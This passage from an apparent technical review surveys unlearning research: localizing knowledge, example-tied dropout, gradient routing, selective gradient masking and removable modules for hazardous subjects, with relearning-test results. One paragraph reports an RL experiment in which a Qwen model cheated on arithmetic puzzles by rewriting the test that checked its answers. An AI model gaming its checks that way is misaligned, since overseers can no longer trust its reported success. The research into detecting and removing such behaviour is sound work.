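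A more serious gap is that, unlike the other methods, OracleGrad is given the location and also uses a different unlearning objective. The comparison doesn't include gradient difference on the whole model or on an equally large random set of weights. Lee and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, with the same objective in both places, and found no benefit from knowing the location. Without this control in *LACUNA*, some of OracleGrad's advantage could come from its objective or from changing only 15% of the eligible weights.

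### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from poor localization. Causal tracing did not predict where edits would work, the methods that Lee and colleagues tested were no better than random choice, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 on *LACUNA*. Failures of unlearning methods that rely on such localization are weak evidence of what correct localization could achieve.

Even so, poor localization can't explain why perfect knowledge of the location didn't help in Lee and colleagues' second experiment. It probably didn't help because they measured outputs, and a network can suppress an answer through changes to many different weights, including ones that never stored it. Retraining both versions of their models on half of the forgotten facts would test this. If the location matters for erasure, less of the other half should return when unlearning had changed the target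 vectors. Seeing that difference might require a method that pushes the target vectors most of the way back to their old values, since stopping as soon as the answers are wrong could leave most of the knowledge in place.

Redundant storage is a different problem that affects ordinary models most. If several layers each hold enough to produce an answer, a method can find one place where the knowledge is stored, wipe it completely and still fail, as resetting the last layers did. Redundancy doesn't arise in the same way in *LACUNA* or in Lee and colleagues' models, because training confined the new facts to chosen weights.

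That confinement makes both experiments easier to interpret but less like real unlearning. In *LACUNA*, the data to forget and the data to retain are stored in separate weights, so OracleGrad can change one set without touching the other. Ordinary training doesn't keep them apart. Liu and Lu's networks stored both a general rule and memorized wrong answers in the same neurons. In such a network, even with a perfect map of where knowledge is stored, unlearning would either be incomplete or damage other knowledge.

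Artificial placement may also make existing methods look worse than they are. *LACUNA* assigns personal data to weights at random, whereas ordinary training makes the largest changes to the weights that most affect the error. A gradient-based method might find knowledge more easily where ordinary training stores it than in a random 5% of the network. *LACUNA*'s scores near 0.5 therefore don't prove that the same methods miss the relevant weights in ordinary models.

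Some evidence suggests that knowing where naturally learned knowledge is stored can help with unlearning it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified MLP value vectors associated with particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly disabling the vectors removed the knowledge from the models' answers. The vectors were therefore necessary for those answers, but only a relearning test could show whether the rest of the network also held the knowledge.

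Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized, and that finding them may not always be realistic. They suggest that developers train models to confine memorized sensitive data to particular weights or modules, so that nobody has to search for it later.

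## Training a model so that knowledge sits in a known place

Developers can decide before training which weights may learn certain knowledge, then delete those weights later, instead of searching for the knowledge after training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give a reason to try this. They trained small language models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, then tried to find and remove the neurons that had memorized them. Strings of random tokens attached to the stories were fairly easy to remove, but removing the stories themselves worked less well and did more harm to the model's other predictions. The researchers argue that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same features it uses to predict other text.

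### Giving each example its own neurons

Maini and colleagues designed a form of dropout that chooses memorization neurons in advance. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. In their version, example-tied dropout, a fixed share of each layer's neurons stays on for every image. Each image also has a small set of the remaining neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the experimenter switches off all but the shared neurons.

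They tested this on a small ResNet trained on data with 10% wrong labels. The table gives accuracy before and after the switch-off. For mislabeled images, it shows how often the network gave the wrong label it had learned.

| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabeled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
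| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Very little of the memory still shows in the network's answers. On CIFAR10, the final network misclassifies 17.3% of new images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong label 1.9% of the time, not far below 3.1%. A network trained with ordinary dropout still gave 99.5% of the wrong labels, so dropout alone doesn't explain the result.

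The clean images that the network lost were mostly ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labeled in the original collection. The network apparently had to memorize these too, so it lost their labels along with the other memorized ones. Increasing the shared part from 10% to 60% of each layer raised accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 93.0%, but also raised the share of wrong labels that survived from 2.9% to 4.9%.

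The shared neurons can also memorize the mislabeled images, because they train on them too. Ghosal and colleagues explain that they mostly don't because, between two appearances of an image, training on the other images changes the shared neurons and partly undoes what they had learned about it. The image's own neurons are idle for most of that time, so they keep what they learned. But Maini and colleagues tested only the network's outputs, so a retraining test might still find traces of the memorized images in the shared neurons.

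Ghosal and colleagues extended the method to language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, using an identifier for each passage to switch on the neurons assigned to that passage. Deleting those neurons closed at least half of the gap between the model's prediction error on repeated stories and on new ones. The remaining gap suggests that the shared neurons had memorized a fair amount.

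### Routing updates by kind of data

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, assign weights to a whole category of data instead of a single example. To update a network, training works backwards from the error $L$ and calculates how much it depends on each component's output $v$, using the components $u$ that read from it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a factor $\alpha$:

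$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $\alpha$ is 0 on every path back to a weight, the current example can't change that weight, although the weight still contributes to the network's output. The experimenter chooses the $\alpha$ values according to the kind of data.

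In their first test of unlearning, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a language model with 28 million weights. They added neurons to some layers. On selected words in the forest stories, the new neurons learned normally while the original ones received reduced or even reversed updates. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

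When every forest story was labeled, gradient routing was no better than existing methods at resisting retraining. Of the models retrained on 64 forest stories, the one first trained on filtered data, with the forest stories left out, resisted best. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage gradient routing had caused. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining, but it made the model worse at other stories.

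They also routed 20 words such as "virus" and "DNA" to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. After brief training on web text to repair the damage, then retraining on two biology documents, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words barely changed the biology figure, so the effect reached related material. However, retraining on two documents is a very mild test.

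### Masking gradients during pretraining

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version, selective gradient masking. In Cloud and colleagues' form, labeled text can still change some weights outside the chosen region, including those that read from the masked neurons. The newer method calculates all the gradients normally, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the region. It treats three kinds of text differently:

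- Text labeled for removal changes only the chosen weights.
- Text labeled as safe to keep passes through the network with the chosen weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- Unlabeled text passes through the whole network and can change every weight.

After training, the developer sets the chosen weights to zero permanently.

The researchers used selective masking to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general performance, the selectively masked model was worse at biology than both comparison models. Selective masking also slowed learning,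 which was equivalent to needing about 5% more training compute.

Masking probably did better because an article on medicine contains some biology among other material, and a filter can only keep or drop the whole article. The masked model retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine than the strictly filtered model, and less biology than the model trained on everything except biology articles.

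The best evidence that the knowledge was gone comes from the relearning test that compared RMU with strict filtering. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, as many as the model trained on strictly filtered data and seven times as many as the model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. The masked model was also slightly worse in general, which could have slowed its recovery a little but is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

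### Why unlabeled examples may end up in the chosen weights

A filter removes only labeled examples, so the model still learns from the unlabeled ones. Cloud and colleagues propose that routing can also capture unlabeled examples, an effect they call absorption. Training on labeled text first builds useful features in the chosen weights. Those features then help predict similar unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

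The two-weight network with a threshold of 1.0 illustrates this. Let $a$ be the chosen weight and $b$ the other, and suppose four fifths of the examples have labels. Labeled examples raise only $a$, while unlabeled ones raise both weights equally. $a$ therefore grows five times as fast as $b$, and when their sum reaches 1.0, $a$ is 0.83 and $b$ is 0.17. Deleting $a$ leaves only 0.17. If $a$ were switched off for unlabeled examples, $b$ would have to reach 1.0 by itself, so the network would still meet the threshold after $a$ was deleted.

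This matches a failure in Cloud and colleagues' comparison. An older method, DEMix, sent labeled forest stories through one module and all other text through another, and it failed to remove knowledge of the forest stories whenever labels were missing.

*Beyond Data Filtering* measures how much knowledge ends up outside the part of the model meant to hold it. The researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the part meant for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and just under one million Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the number left unlabeled. This percentage fell as model size increased, but the 64-million-weight model was the largest they tested.

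In a larger test, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) gave a model with 800 million weights a small extra module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored how much the model still knew about a subject after its module was removed. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts the removed subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. With half the labels missing, routing scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85.

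These results show that routing works despite missing labels, but it is less certain that absorption explains why. In the bilingual model, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the chosen weights than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests, and Roland and colleagues also consider the explanation unsettled.

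### When the rest of the network depends on the deleted part

The chosen weights can also help the model handle ordinary text. The other weights then learn less than they need to handle it alone, so deleting the chosen weights makes the model worse on ordinary text.

Ghosal and colleagues tested plain gradient masking, in which repeated stories could change only the memorization neurons and all other text could change only the rest. Even with every neuron switched on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew as training continued. The researchers also prove, for a simple two-layer network, that the remaining neurons differ from those of a network that never saw the memorized example. This is because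 the memorization neurons affect the output, and therefore the errors from which the others learn.

Selective masking counters this by switching off the chosen weights for text labeled as safe. That may be why it reduced general performance only modestly, although the two experiments differ too much in scale to compare directly.

Developers also have to choose the categories before training. If they discover a new danger afterwards, there is no module to delete.

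Even perfect placement can't prevent a model from rebuilding an ability from related knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories that excluded certain topics. On the missing topics, these models still scored 0.78 on average, and 0.87 after brief fine-tuning. A model can evidently learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict one about aliens. Virology is more specialized, but a model that knows general biology and chemistry would still relearn it more easily. A user could also supply some of the missing information in a prompt.

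### Results on larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, removing modules gave results close to those of models trained separately on filtered data, and training took a fifth of the compute needed for five such models. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, whereas the Wikipedia experiment needed 92 million. A simpler method did about as well when all the labels were available. It trains the main model without the restricted subjects, then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each one.

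Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts in models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. They added eight experts to every layer and trained only these new experts on hazardous text, while training the original experts on general text. They then removed the new experts and applied RMU to the remaining model. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

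| Model tested | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts put back, then removed again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

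Removing the new experts left much of the knowledge in place. The fine-tuning used general instructions with the life sciences left out, yet it returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores before RMU. RMU had evidently hidden most of the remaining knowledge without erasing it. Jin and colleagues emphasize the lower scores in the fifth row, but only someone who still has the removed experts can fine-tune that way. Anyone who downloads the stripped model and fine-tunes it gets the scores in the fourth row. These are still better than with RMU alone, so moving the knowledge did help.

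Ward and colleagues routed a behaviour instead of a subject. During reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles by rewriting the test that checked its answers. Whenever a monitor detected cheating, only a set of added neurons could learn from that attempt. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted those neurons, and almost never afterwards. They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights in a similar way. They warn that deleting the neurons may also remove useful skills, and that undetected kinds of cheating may survive if they differ too much from the detected kinds.

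### What such a deletion can prove

When a researcher deletes a component from an ordinary model and a fact disappears, another copy may remain elsewhere. Training can rule this out if text containing the fact never changes any weight outside a chosen region, and the region is switched off for all other text. The remaining weights then develop as if the fact had never been in the training data. The two-weight network with $b$ frozen at 0 works the same way. If no other text implies the fact, as with an invented phone number, deleting the region leaves nothing to recover. No later test is then needed to show that the fact was stored in the region, because the training method ensures it.

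None of the methods described here fully meets these conditions. Example-tied dropout trains its shared neurons on every image. In the bilingual experiment, both languages changed the embeddings, and most of the English text passed through the whole network. Roland and colleagues also let about half of the batches on restricted subjects change the main network, which improves performance on those subjects when their modules are on. Jin and colleagues started from models in which the knowledge was already spread out. *LACUNA*, by Boglioni and colleagues, comes closer because its personal details are invented and its masks are strict, but ordinary text still passes through the chosen weights.

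These compromises preserve performance or make up for missing labels, but they make a relearning test necessary again to find out what knowledge remains after the deletion. If every label is correct, filtering the data gives the same guarantee, although the developer then has no version of the model that keeps the knowledge for trusted users.

The guarantee also applies only to a network trained in this way, not to an ordinary model that learned the same fact.
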